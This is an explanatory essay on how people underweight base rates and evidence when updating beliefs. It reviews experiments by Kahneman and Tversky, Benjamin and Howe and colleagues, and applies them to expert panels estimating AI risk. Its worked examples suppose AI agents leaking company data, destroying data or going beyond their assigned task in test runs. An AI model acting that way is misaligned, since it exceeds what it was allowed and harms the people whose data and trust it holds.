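Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and gave the probability that each person described was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful man with no interest in politics who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

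Nobody knows exactly how much better Jack's description fits engineers than lawyers, but the experiment doesn't require that number. The likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so their posterior odds should differ by the same factor as their prior odds:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44

People told that there were few engineers answered 50% on average, and people told that there were many answered 55%, so their odds differed by a factor of only 1.2.

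Participants did use the base rate when they had no description of the person, answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other for someone picked at random. Kahneman and Tversky also included Dick, a capable and well-liked man whose description contained no useful information about his job. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so participants seemed to ignore the base rate even when the description was useless. Later experiments have reproduced the result many times for informative descriptions, but Benjamin reports mixed results for useless ones.

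People may neglect base rates even when they know their evidence is poor. In the same article, 114 psychology graduate students read a description of a student called Tom W., based on personality tests. More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. Yet the graduate students expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time. An AI expert could similarly doubt that a benchmark predicts real harm and still base the estimate on a striking score.

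### How both errors can occur together

It may seem that people who neglect the base rate must overreact to new evidence. An equation that goes back to the economist David Grether shows why this need not be so:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Bayes' theorem is the case in which c and d are both 1. A person is conservative if c is below 1 and neglects the base rate if d is below 1. The same person can do both, since c and d are separate numbers.

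In Edwards's example, the urns were equally likely, so the log prior odds were zero and d had no effect. Answers of 70% to 80% imply a c between 0.25 and 0.41. Comparing the two groups in the engineer problem cancels out the likelihood ratio, and the factor of 1.2 implies a d of about 0.12. The results don't conflict, because the first experiment measured c and the second measured d.

Suppose that 1% of a company's AI systems have a certain fault. A test catches 80% of the faulty systems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The test flags a system, and Fiona, a safety engineer, has to say how likely it is to be faulty. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 80/10 = 8, so the posterior odds should be 8 to 99. Here is what Fiona would answer with different weights:

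| | c | d | Fiona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 1 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Base-rate neglect | 1 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Conservatism | 0.5 | 1 | 2.8% |

If she answers 67%, she might scrap the system, although more than nine in ten flagged systems are sound. An answer of 2.8% might lead her to release a system whose risk of a fault is almost three times as high as she thinks.

### Benjamin's pooled estimates

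Benjamin combined results from 16 papers on problems like the one with the urns, and separately averaged estimates from papers in which people updated after each new piece of evidence:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence shown at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The same, only experiments that paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Evidence shown piece by piece | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Every average is below 1, so people typically show both base-rate neglect and conservatism. Paying them for accurate answers made them less conservative but didn't eliminate either error. The estimates varied a lot between papers. In papers where people saw evidence piece by piece, c ranged from 0.25 to 1.23 and d from 0.51 to 1.88.

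The value of c depends on the problem. It averages 0.70 when people see a single chip, and it falls as samples grow or as each chip becomes more informative. In Fiona's test, with d = 0.60, she would answer 21% if c were 0.70, nearly three times the correct probability. If c were 0.20, she would answer 8.8%, which is almost right because her two errors nearly cancel. A facilitator therefore can't correct an expert's estimate by plugging in these averages, and a good answer doesn't prove that the expert weighed the information properly.

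Neglecting the base rate can make people less confident after seeing evidence that supports their view. Benjamin describes an experiment by Griffin and Tversky (1992) in which participants started with a 90% probability that a source produced one kind of signal 60% of the time, and a 10% probability that it did so 40% of the time. They then saw ten signals. When five were of that kind, the evidence favoured neither possibility, so the answer should have stayed at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. When seven were of that kind, the answer should have risen to 98%, but the median was 85%. An expert who is 90% sure that a system is safe could similarly become less sure after a mildly reassuring test.

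### Strength and weight

In another part of that work, Griffin and Tversky asked which features of a sample people respond to. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how lopsided the sample is, from its weight, meaning how large it is. An earlier experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which Benjamin also describes, shows how little weight can matter. Two decks of cards were equally likely. In one deck, two-thirds of the cards carried the letter a, and in the other, one-third did. Different groups saw samples of different sizes with the same proportions:

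| Cards with a | Other cards | Correct probability of the first deck | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 | 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 | 20 | 99.9999% | 70% |

Griffin and Tversky found a milder version of this. In their twelve problems, a sample's lopsidedness had an exponent of 0.81 and its size an exponent of 0.31, where both should have been 1. At 0.31, a sample ten times as large only doubles the judged log odds, although it should multiply them by ten. Benjamin couldn't reproduce these figures from the published medians and got 1.02 and 0.17, but he still found that people gave sample size too little weight. His pooled data give 0.85 and 0.41.

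For AI, this could make a few vivid demonstrations too persuasive. Suppose an agent fails at a kind of task either 60% or 40% of the time, and both rates are equally likely at first. Three failures in three runs and ten failures in seventeen runs both raise the probability of the higher rate to 77%, because each sample contains three more failures than successes. In Griffin and Tversky's problems with the same numbers, people gave less extreme answers for the larger sample.

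### Weak signals and strong ones

Most of the older experiments used fairly informative evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suspected that this explained why conservatism was so common. They ran an online experiment with 500 participants, who saw one card from one of two equally likely decks. They varied how different the decks were, so that some cards gave almost no information about which deck they came from and others made it nearly certain.

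People overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. The switch came at a signal that should move a person from 50% to 64%. On average, people treated the log likelihood ratio S as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. In Grether's equation, this means that c is above 1 for weak evidence and falls as the evidence gets stronger. The formula gives these typical answers for someone who starts at 50%:

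| Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 8 | 89% | 82% |
| 20 | 95% | 88% |

The error for a single weak signal is small, but it can add up. Ten independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and all pointing the same way, should move someone from 50% to 72%. Someone who makes the typical error after each signal reaches 81%. This could happen to an expert who follows AI news daily and adjusts a forecast after every minor story. The effect depends on her updating on the stories one at a time, because people who saw three signals together paid too little attention to how many there were.

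When participants could buy cards before guessing, they bought too many cards with weak signals and too few with strong ones. A company that chose its tests this way would run many cheap tests that barely distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, and too few expensive tests that distinguish them well.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same result in a more realistic experiment, which they added to the version they published in 2025. But factors other than signal strength also matter. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* attributes the pattern to limited attention. In its model, the pattern appears when people overlook one feature of a problem but can break down when they overlook several.

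Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the question they are asked. In experiments reported in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2021), people underreacted when they had to infer something from a signal. Augenblick and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that other kinds of question can lead to overreaction. An expert might therefore react too little when asked whether a system is faulty and too much when asked to forecast its next results.

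### When the system may have changed

A company may replace the model behind an AI service at any time, whereas the urn stays the same while people draw chips from it. A run of odd results from the service can therefore be chance or a sign that the system has changed. Massey and Wu (2005) studied how people detect such changes and found, in Augenblick and colleagues' summary, that people give signals too much weight relative to the environment that produces them.

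Suppose a monitoring result is three times as likely if somebody has changed the system as it is if nobody has. If changes happen in 1% of weeks, the result should raise the probability of a change this week to 2.9%. If they happen in 20% of weeks, it should raise it to 43%. An analyst who ignores how often the system changes might say 20% in both cases, which is too high for the stable system and too low for the unstable one. A facilitator should therefore tell experts how often the developer changes the system before asking them what a surprising result means.

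### Professionals, traders and trained forecasters

Students and online volunteers took most of these tests, but Benjamin's review gives some reason to doubt that professionals do better. In a well-known test, a taxi causes an accident at night in a city where 85% of taxis are blue and 15% are green. A witness who is right 80% of the time says the taxi was green. The correct probability that it was green is 41%, but the most common answer is 80%, which ignores the base rate completely. Law students neglected the base rate about as much as other students did. In another study, school psychologists assessing learning disabilities were more confident but less accurate when they had details about the individual child as well as base rates.

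Training can reduce conservatism. Undergraduates who had received 114 hours of lectures and practice with probabilities came much closer to the answers given by Bayes' theorem than untrained undergraduates did. Other participants were told the correct answer after each of 60 problems, and their conservatism disappeared. But they then overreacted on a kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, apparently because they had learned to give more extreme answers without learning to judge the evidence.

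Changing the wording is easier than training people. Base-rate neglect is weaker, but still present, when the problem uses counts instead of probabilities. It also falls sharply when people can see how the base rate relates to the cause, as when they are told that blue taxis cause 85% of accidents. Fiona may pay more attention to "10 of the last 1,000 systems we built this way had the fault" than to "the base rate is 1%".

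Traders have money at stake and plenty of practice, but nobody knows the correct probability of the events they bet on. Augenblick and colleagues avoided the need to know it by using a property of Bayes' theorem. A forecaster who gives an event probability p has uncertainty p(1 − p), which falls to zero when the outcome is known. If she updates correctly, the squared changes in her probability must on average add up to her initial uncertainty.

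For a forecast that starts at 25%, the squared changes should add up to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on average. Each move between 25% and 45% adds 0.04, so a forecaster who makes five such moves exceeds that total. One such forecast doesn't prove overreaction, but a long record of them would. An organisation can run this check on its own AI forecasts without knowing what the right probabilities were.

The researchers applied the rule to more than 20,000 sporting events and to prices of options on the American stock market. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak evidence about it, and too little near the end, when news was strong evidence. This matches the experiment, although a market price also reflects traders' attitudes to risk and isn't any one person's belief.

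The evidence from trained forecasters is more encouraging. Atanasov and colleagues analysed a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions in *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020). The most accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and by small amounts. Weaker forecasters tended to confirm their first answer or make rare, large changes.

Small updates aren't always better. Someone who follows political news closely will often have many small reasons to update, but a single AI test can be much more informative. If Fiona had started at 20%, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 8 should have taken her to 67%, and moving only to 25% would have been a serious error. The people in all these studies were also estimating something other than AI risk, so AI experts may typically make different errors.

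### What an answer of 20% could mean

Suppose Fiona says that the flagged system has a 20% chance of being faulty. The correct answer was 7.5%, so it looks as if she neglected the base rate. But her answer fits all of these explanations:

| What Fiona may have done | Numbers that give 20% |
|---|---|
| Weighed the test correctly and neglected the base rate | c = 1, d = 0.75 |
| Underweighted both | c = 0.5, d = 0.53 |
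| Used the base rate correctly and overreacted to the test | c = 1.54, d = 1 |
| Applied Bayes' theorem to a different base rate | 3% of systems faulty |
| Applied Bayes' theorem to a different false-alarm rate | 3.2% of sound systems flagged |

Grether's equation has two unknown weights, so one answer cannot determine both. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, point out that a single prior estimate and a single observation can never show which weight is responsible for an error. Studies that estimate both weights usually do so for a whole group, so they don't show how the two errors combine in one person.

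In the last two rows of the table, Fiona would have made no error in reasoning. Howe and colleagues cite Mandel (2014), who notes that researchers usually assume people's priors match the supplied base rate instead of measuring them. Participants may have reasons to doubt that rate. Suppose Fiona thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the 1% figure is out of date and that 10% of current systems have the fault. Her prior for this system is then 2.8%, and Bayes' theorem gives 19% after the flag. An observer who assumes a prior of 1% would wrongly accuse her of base-rate neglect.

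Even the engineer problem allows for such doubts. People who used the base rate for a person picked at random clearly believed the numbers of engineers and lawyers. But they might have doubted that the psychologists picked Jack's description at random, in which case the base rate is weaker evidence about him. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, considered random selection crucial to the problem. According to Benjamin, they found that whether people neglected the base rate after a useless description depended on how the researchers set up the task.

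People can also look conservative because they distrust the data. *The importance of being conservative* shows that Bayes' theorem gives odds that are too extreme if the user wrongly assumes that the data are reliable, and that overlooking dependence between the data is likely to have the same effect. Both mistakes are common outside the laboratory, so someone who roughly allows for them will update less than the textbook calculation implies and may be closer to the truth.

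Doubt about the information they are given is unlikely to fully explain why people underweight evidence and base rates. In many of the chip experiments, researchers drew the chips in front of the participants, who had little reason to question the proportions or the draws. These participants still gave too little weight to both.

With AI, though, forecasters often have good reasons for doubt, because a base rate usually comes from older systems and a test result may describe a version that the developer has since replaced. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody has replaced Fiona's system since the test, and that any replacement would have the usual 1% risk of a fault. The correct probability is then 0.7 × 7.5% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 5.5%. If Fiona gave that figure, an observer who didn't know about the possible replacement would judge her mildly conservative, with a c of 0.85.

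To rule out some of these explanations, a facilitator should ask Fiona, before she sees the result, what share of systems she thinks have the fault, how often she thinks the test flags faulty systems, and how often she thinks it flags sound ones. He can then apply Bayes' theorem to her numbers. Such questions could also have shown whether the expert in SaferAI's study whose estimate was far below the supplied baseline had overlooked it or disbelieved it.

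Fiona was judging a single system, so one probability fully described her prior. If she were estimating what share of all systems have the fault, the width of her prior would matter too, as it did for Ana and Ben. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found in an experiment that overprecision makes people update less. An expert whose prior is too narrow can therefore apply Bayes' theorem perfectly and still update too little.

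## What full distributions change in the diagnosis

How far an expert should move depends on how sure she was beforehand, and a best guess doesn't record that. Ben's prior for the number of leaks a year was Gamma(1, 0.5), as if he had seen one leak in half a year. His colleague Greta has seen 20 leaks in 10 product-years, so her prior is Gamma(20, 10). Both expect 2 leaks a year. Suppose the company's agent then leaks data 6 times in its first year, and both apply the gamma rule correctly:

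| | Ben | Greta |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Gamma(1, 0.5) | Gamma(20, 10) |
| Mean before | 2 | 2 |
| Posterior | Gamma(7, 1.5) | Gamma(26, 11) |
| Mean after | 4.7 | 2.4 |

If you look only at the means, Greta seems conservative, but like Ana she is right to move so little.

### An error that the means conceal

Point estimates can also hide a real mistake. Hugo has the same prior as Ben but gives the evidence only half its weight, so he treats six leaks in a year as if they were three leaks in half a year. Ines starts from Gamma(2, 1) and makes no mistake:

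| | Hugo | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before | 2 | 2 |
| Posterior | Gamma(4, 1) | Gamma(8, 2) |
| Mean after | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation after | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 90% interval after | 1.4 to 7.8 | 2.0 to 6.6 |

Ines and Hugo have matching best guesses both before and after the evidence, although Hugo's second guess should have been 4.7. With the full distributions, we can subtract the settings of each person's prior from those of their posterior to see how they updated. Ines added 6 leaks and one year, while Hugo added 3 leaks and half a year.

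### When the width shouldn't matter

The width of a prior matters for a rate or a proportion, but not for the probability of a single yes-or-no event. Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that 10% or 30% of a company's systems have a fault. Her probability that one particular system is faulty is therefore 20%. If a test that is four times as likely to flag a faulty system as a sound one flags this system, her probability rises to 50% by Bayes' theorem.

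She gets the same answer if she works through both possibilities. A share of 10% would give a posterior of 31%, and a share of 30% would give 63%. The average of these is 47%, but the flag also makes the higher share more likely, raising its probability from 50% to 59%. With these weights, the average is exactly 50%. A colleague who is certain that the share is 20% should also say 50%.

People don't seem to follow this rule. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed 118 people at a Californian university grids of 100 squares, with white squares standing for successful projects and black ones for failures. Participants saw some grids for a quarter of a second and others for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares. They estimated the chance that a randomly chosen project was a success, then revised that estimate after seeing the result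 of a test that was right 60% or 80% of the time.

After a brief look, participants moved about 8 percentage points less than Bayes' theorem required given the priors they had just stated, and after a long look, about 12 points less. In Grether's equation, the weight on the evidence fell from 0.35 to 0.24 and the weight on the prior rose from 0.76 to 0.88. Most participants also endorsed the mistake, with 97 of the 118 agreeing that people who are more confident in their initial belief should respond less to the test.

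Everyone saw the brief grids before the long ones, so tiredness may account for some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason for facilitators to find out what kind of quantity an expert has in mind. An expert's confidence in their earlier estimate can justify a small change in an incident rate, but not in the probability that one particular system is faulty.

### A bag of chips and eleven sliders

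Howe and colleagues wanted to measure both errors in the same person on a single problem, which is impossible with point estimates. They illustrate why with two perfect reasoners who both expect a third of the chips in a bag to be red. One has a Beta(0.25, 0.5) prior, which means that the bag is probably almost all blue but may be almost all red. The other has a Beta(2, 4) prior and expects a mixture with more blue than red. Then someone draws a red chip. The reasoner who suspected an extreme bag now expects 1.25/1.75, or 71%, of the chips to be red, and the other expects 3/7, or 43%. (The caption of their figure prints 0.74 for the 71%, but the arithmetic gives 0.71.)

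In their experiments, online volunteers saw a picture of a bag of red and blue chips and drew a histogram of what it might contain by moving eleven sliders, one for the probability that 0% of the chips were red, one for 10%, and so on up to 100%. The sliders started at random heights, and the program kept the probabilities adding up to 100%. Participants then saw five chips, four red and one blue, and drew a new histogram.

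The researchers described each person by two weights. The weight β shows how much of the stated prior the person used:

effective prior = β × stated prior + (1 − β) × flat prior

A flat prior gives every proportion the same probability. With β = 1 people use their stated prior, and with β = 0 they ignore it, which is complete base-rate neglect.

The weight γ shows how much the chips counted. For a proportion x of red chips, the evidence enters the calculation as

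x^(γ × red chips) × (1 − x)^(γ × blue chips)

With γ = 0.4, five chips have the influence of two, which is conservatism, and with γ = 2 they have the influence of ten. A computer searched for the β and γ that brought the model's posterior closest to the one each person had drawn.

### How the two weights change the curve

A smaller example shows why a whole curve can separate the two errors. Suppose an expert considers five values for the share of test runs in which an AI agent goes beyond its task. Her prior favours 30%. Testers then report that the agent went beyond its task in 4 of 5 runs. These are the posteriors that different weights produce, rounded to whole percentages:

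| Share of runs | Stated prior | Bayes' theorem | β = 0, γ = 1 | β = 1, γ = 0.5 | β = 0, γ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| 30% | 50% | 18% | 3% | 37% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 39% | 18% | 35% | 22% |
| 70% | 7% | 31% | 41% | 19% | 25% |
| 90% | 3% | 12% | 38% | 8% | 25% |
| Mean | 35% | 58% | 73% | 49% | 58% |

Ignoring the prior moves the peak towards the data, while giving the evidence half weight keeps it closer to the prior. The last column shows someone who makes both errors severely, ignoring the prior and using only a seventh of the evidence. Their mean is still 58%, the same as the correct answer, so anyone who asked only for a best guess would miss both errors. The full curve shows them because it gives a 10% chance to a share of 10%, which the test results almost rule out.

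### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Howe and colleagues recruited 452 people and kept 362 after checks. To test whether drawing a prior changes what people do next, they asked only 107 of the 362 to draw one. Those 107 then drew a posterior after five chips, and another after as many more chips as they wanted. The other 255 drew only a posterior, after either five chips or as many as they liked. *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (2020) also raises the concern that asking for a prior may make people more alert to uncertainty, and so more Bayesian than they would otherwise be. In Howe and colleagues' experiment, the average posteriors were much the same with and without a prior, so asking for one probably did little harm.

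Participants had been told nothing about the bag, and their average prior was fairly flat, with a small peak at 50% red. After five chips, the average posterior peaked at 80%, the proportion of red chips in the sample. The model fitted this posterior best with β = 0 and γ = 0.55. As a group, people seemed to ignore their priors and to give five chips the weight of fewer than three.

The second experiment supplied the prior, to see whether people would use one that they hadn't had to invent. Participants learned that an earlier participant had usually found about 80% red chips, or that this person had seen no pattern, with a matching histogram in each case. The third experiment compared people who drew their own prior with people who received the average prior from the first experiment. Here are the results for individuals:

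| | People | β below 0.1 | β above 0.9 | γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own prior, five chips | 107 | 51.4% | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Experiment 1: own prior, more chips | 107 | 56.1% | 22.4% | 57.9% |
| Experiment 2: supplied prior with a peak at 80% | 121 | 38.8% | 3.3% | 38.8% |
| Experiment 2: supplied flat prior | 118 | – | – | 61.0% |
| Experiment 3: own prior | 128 | 43.8% | 23.4% | 51.6% |
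| Experiment 3: supplied prior | 133 | 26.3% | 41.4% | 70.7% |

About half of the people in the first experiment almost completely ignored the prior they had just drawn. In the third experiment, supplying the prior cut this share from 43.8% to 26.3%. But it also raised the share of people who updated conservatively from 51.6% to 70.7%, so a facilitator who supplies a base rate should check that experts still respond to the evidence.

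The individual results also show less conservatism than the group result. The group's γ of 0.55 suggests that people typically gave the chips about half their proper weight, but only about half of the individuals in that condition had a γ below 1. Many people gave the chips too much weight, and one drew a curve sharp enough for 113 chips when there were only five. The group's curve is flatter than most individual curves because averaging curves that peak in different places produces a broad hump. An analyst who fits γ to a panel's average distribution could therefore diagnose conservatism in a panel where hardly anyone is conservative.

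Howe and colleagues found no clear relationship in any experiment between the weight people gave the prior and the weight they gave the evidence. They had expected people who neglected the prior to give the evidence more weight. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.18, although samples of this size could miss a weak relationship. If the two weights are also unrelated among AI experts, a facilitator has to measure both.

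### Stated and effective priors

A β near zero shows that someone's posterior doesn't fit the prior they drew, but they may not have neglected their actual prior, because the drawing may have misrepresented what they believed. Participants in the first experiment had no information about the bag, and many may have considered every proportion equally likely. Crosetto and colleagues found that people put extra probability in the middle of a form even when they know the true distribution is flat. If the chip participants did the same, they drew a peak at 50% that they didn't believe in and were right to ignore it when they updated.

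Howe and colleagues do not settle on an explanation. People may have been less confident in their priors than their histograms implied, or they may have found it easier to start from a flat prior. A third possibility comes from Sarnoff's experiment on evidence that arrives gradually, which indicates that people reconsider all the evidence they have seen at each step instead of simply revising the last belief they stated.

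Participants who received a prior may have had good reason to discount it, because it came from a stranger's remark. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 39% chance that the remark applies to this bag, and otherwise considers every proportion equally likely. Her correct prior is 0.39 times the supplied histogram plus 0.61 times a flat one. Her β under the model would be 0.39, the same as the value for the whole group with the peaked prior. The model would therefore classify her as neglecting base rates, even though she reasoned carefully.

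The same is true of γ. An expert who thinks five test runs share so many conditions that they contain only as much information as two independent runs should use a γ of 0.4. So β and γ measure how people used the information, and only a separate question about trust can show whether they were wrong to use it that way.

### Priors that are too flat to neglect

The method also requires that the expert's prior not be flat. Mixing a flat prior with another flat prior changes nothing, so every β fits equally well. The table therefore has no β for the supplied flat prior.

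Nearly flat priors cause a similar problem. Suppose an expert gives the five shares in the earlier example probabilities of 18%, 21%, 22%, 21% and 18%. After 4 oversteps in 5 runs, someone who ignores this prior and someone who uses it fully will draw posteriors that differ by at most 4 percentage points on any bar. A small slip with a slider could therefore move the estimate of β from 1 to 0. Many people in the first and third experiments had a β near one of these two extremes, and such errors may have produced some of those estimates.

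Howe, Perfors and colleagues, in *Supplemental materials for Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, tested whether their method could recover known weights. They used the model to generate a posterior from each participant's prior and weights, then estimated the weights again from that posterior. The original and recovered weights correlated at 0.97 or higher. This shows that when a posterior follows the model, these priors have enough shape for the calculation to work. People's slider responses contain errors that the model doesn't generate, so the test is weaker evidence of how precise the estimates for individuals are.

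The prior must also differ from the evidence. In the second experiment, the supplied prior and the sample both peaked at 80% red, so a sharp peak at 80% could come from someone who used the prior or from someone who overweighted the chips. When the researchers excluded people whose curves the model fitted poorly, the group's β rose from 0.39 to 0.66, and they advise caution about these estimates. The comparison in the third experiment avoids the ambiguity between prior and sample, so it is better evidence that people use a prior more when somebody gives it to them.

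### Other ways to weight a prior

Mixing the prior with a flat one is only one way to model neglect. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) describes a rule that raises the prior and the likelihood to separate powers, and notes that researchers who fit Grether's equation are in effect using this rule. With d as the power for the prior and γ as the power for the evidence, it reads:

posterior ∝ prior^d × likelihood^γ

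The two models give similar results for common outcomes but very different ones for rare outcomes. Suppose an expert gives one of the five shares a probability of 0.01% and neglects her prior slightly, with a weight of 0.9. The mixing model adds a tenth of a flat prior, which raises the probability of this share 200-fold, to about 2%. Using 0.9 as a power instead raises it to only about 0.02%. An analyst studying how experts update on unlikely disasters could find that the mixing model fits badly only because no expert's beliefs change that much.

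The mixing model has two further drawbacks for AI risk. Howe and colleagues limited β to values between 0 and 1, so the model can't represent an expert who overweights the prior, and it will tend to make that expert look conservative instead. Incident rates also have no upper limit, so no flat prior covers them all. The analyst would have to choose a maximum, which the rule with powers doesn't require. For example, a prior that is flat between 0 and 100 incidents a year gives a 90% chance to rates above 10.

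An average weight on the base rate can look reasonable even if most individual answers fit neither Bayes' theorem nor any degree of base rate neglect. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) reports an experiment with point estimates in which the average weight was 0.45, where 1 is correct and 0 is complete neglect. But 57% of the individual answers lay outside the range between the answers those two weights would give.

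### Do professionals make the same errors?

The chip experiments tested members of the public, who earned 60 pence each, on a subject they had no reason to care about. An AI expert has a prior built from years of work and may have defended it in public. Follow-up research also seems limited. By April 2025, an index of economics research listed only one work citing the article by Howe and colleagues, though the index may miss work in psychology.

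A closer comparison comes from development aid. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, obtained full prior and posterior distributions from 378 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, most of them at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank or workshops the banks ran. Participants spread probability over the possible effects of programmes such as free school meals. They then saw invented results from two further studies, with narrow, wide or no error margins, and spread the probability again.

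Policymakers had narrower priors than researchers, although they said they knew less about the programmes. All the groups seemed to pay too little attention to the error margins, but only some of the statistical tests showed this clearly. The groups also updated more on good news than on bad. In a simulation, a typical participant who saw six new studies would have a 95% interval 2.2 percentage points wide, while Bayes' theorem would give 3.2.

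These professionals tended to become too certain, whereas many of the chip participants stayed too uncertain. The tasks differ too much to show that expertise caused the difference, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that AI experts are conservative because volunteers with chips often were. The professionals' individual answers were also very noisy. Only 55% of the new means lay between the professional's old mean and the result they had seen, where a correct answer would normally fall. The rest moved in the wrong direction or overshot the evidence.

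Research psychologists look more like the conservative half of the chip participants. *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021) tracked their beliefs before and after four large replication projects. They updated as much as they had predicted, but less than they should under a Bayesian model "if they trust the results". That condition matters because a psychologist who suspects that a replication was badly done should update less. *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns* (Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller, 2022) used experiments on opinion polls to model how precise people think a poll is separately from how much they rely on their priors. Participants treated polls as rather imprecise but still gave them more weight than their own priors.

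Even a professional's stated uncertainty may contain little information about how accurate their forecast will be. *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* (Del Negro, Casarin and Bassetti, 2023) studies American economic forecasters who give probabilities for ranges of future growth. When forecasting about two years ahead, those who stated less uncertainty were no more accurate.

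### Diagnosing one member of an AI panel

These experiments suggest a procedure for a panel that estimates AI incident rates. Suppose Jonas, a panel member, is estimating the yearly rate at which a certain kind of agent destroys data at a large company. He has a record of incidents with older agents, and the facilitator fits his prior as Gamma(9, 4), which peaks at 2 incidents a year and has a mean of 2.25.

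Before showing any new evidence, the facilitator checks whether Jonas believes the curve he has drawn. The facilitator can ask, "If next year brought 12 unrelated incidents, what rate would you expect after that?" Jonas's prior implies an answer of 4.2. If he says 5.7, he trusts his curve only about half as much as its width implies, and the facilitator should ask why and let him widen it.

The panel then agrees on a description of the new evidence, here 6 incidents in one year of use. The description should include the definition of an incident, the exposure and how people found the cases. Plain counts are probably best, because Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to a result's precision when shown the sample size than when shown the equivalent error margins.

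Before Jonas revises his estimate, the facilitator also asks him how likely six incidents would be if the true rate were 2, and if it were 6. For independent incidents, the Poisson formula gives 1.2% and 16%, a likelihood ratio of 13. Jonas answers 6% and 22%, a ratio of only 3.7. He explains that the six incidents came in three pairs, each caused by a single faulty update. Raising the ratio for independent incidents to the power 0.5 also gives 3.7, so Jonas thinks this evidence deserves half the usual weight.

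He then gives his posterior in the same format as his prior, since a different form could change the width by itself. The facilitator fits it as Gamma(8, 2.5):

| | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas's posterior, Gamma(8, 2.5) | 3.2 | 1.6 to 5.3 |
| Bayes' theorem with both weights at 1, Gamma(15, 5) | 3.0 | 1.8 to 4.4 |

Judged by the means, Jonas made almost no error. To find his weights, the facilitator can use the rule with powers, which turns one gamma distribution into another. If the prior is Gamma(a, b), the evidence is k events in exposure t, and the posterior is Gamma(A, B), then

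A − 1 = d(a − 1) + γk

B = db + γt

For Jonas this gives 7 = 8d + 6γ and 2.5 = 4d + γ, so d and γ are both 0.5. He gave both his prior and the evidence half their full weight. Together, the two discounts barely change the mean, but they widen the interval.

This calculation would have failed if there had been 2 incidents that year, because the right-hand sides would have been 8d + 2γ and 4d + γ, and the first is twice the second. The evidence would have agreed with the peak of his prior, as it did in the second chip experiment. The facilitator therefore needs evidence that differs from what the expert thought most likely.

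Solving two equations for two unknowns will also usually give weights when the responses are careless. If Jonas had given the same mean of 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 1.13, his weights would have been 0.62 and 0.71. One question is enough to start a conversation with him, but judging his habits requires several questions with different priors and evidence. Even then, the weights may vary because he treats some kinds of evidence differently.

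Jonas's γ of 0.5 matches the likelihood ratio he gave before he revised his estimate. He disputes the weight of the evidence, and the panel can check his reason by looking at what caused the incidents. If he is right about the pairs, he wasn't conservative, and the other panel members should discount the evidence too. Conservatism would be the better explanation if he had accepted the ratio of 13 and still used a γ of 0.5.

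The half weight on his prior still needs explaining. Jonas might say that the older agents had less access to company data, so their record deserves less weight than he first gave it. In that case he should have drawn a wider prior, Gamma(5, 2), which also peaks at 2. Updating that prior on 3 incidents in half a year gives exactly the Gamma(8, 2.5) he reported, so he can keep his posterior, and the facilitator should record the corrected prior next to the original. But people can invent such reasons afterwards. If Jonas had answered 4.2 to the question about 12 incidents and can't say what has changed since, he has probably neglected his base rate. The facilitator should then show him the posterior that his own prior implies and ask whether he wants to revise his answer.

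## Updating on new evaluation results

Jonas revised his estimate after six incidents had happened. People who plan for new AI capabilities want to know earlier how a test result would change the estimated risk, so researchers ask experts for a conditional forecast, which is what they would believe if an AI model passed a certain test. Once a model passes, the experts can give their actual revised estimate. For someone who follows Bayes' theorem, the two estimates are the same if they have learned only the test result in between. In practice, experts also learn other things, the real result rarely matches the imagined one exactly, and people may not react as they expected.

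### A risk of 0.3% or 1.5%

The largest set of conditional forecasts about AI and biological weapons comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

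The participants then considered 13 capabilities that AI models might gain. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI could do this.

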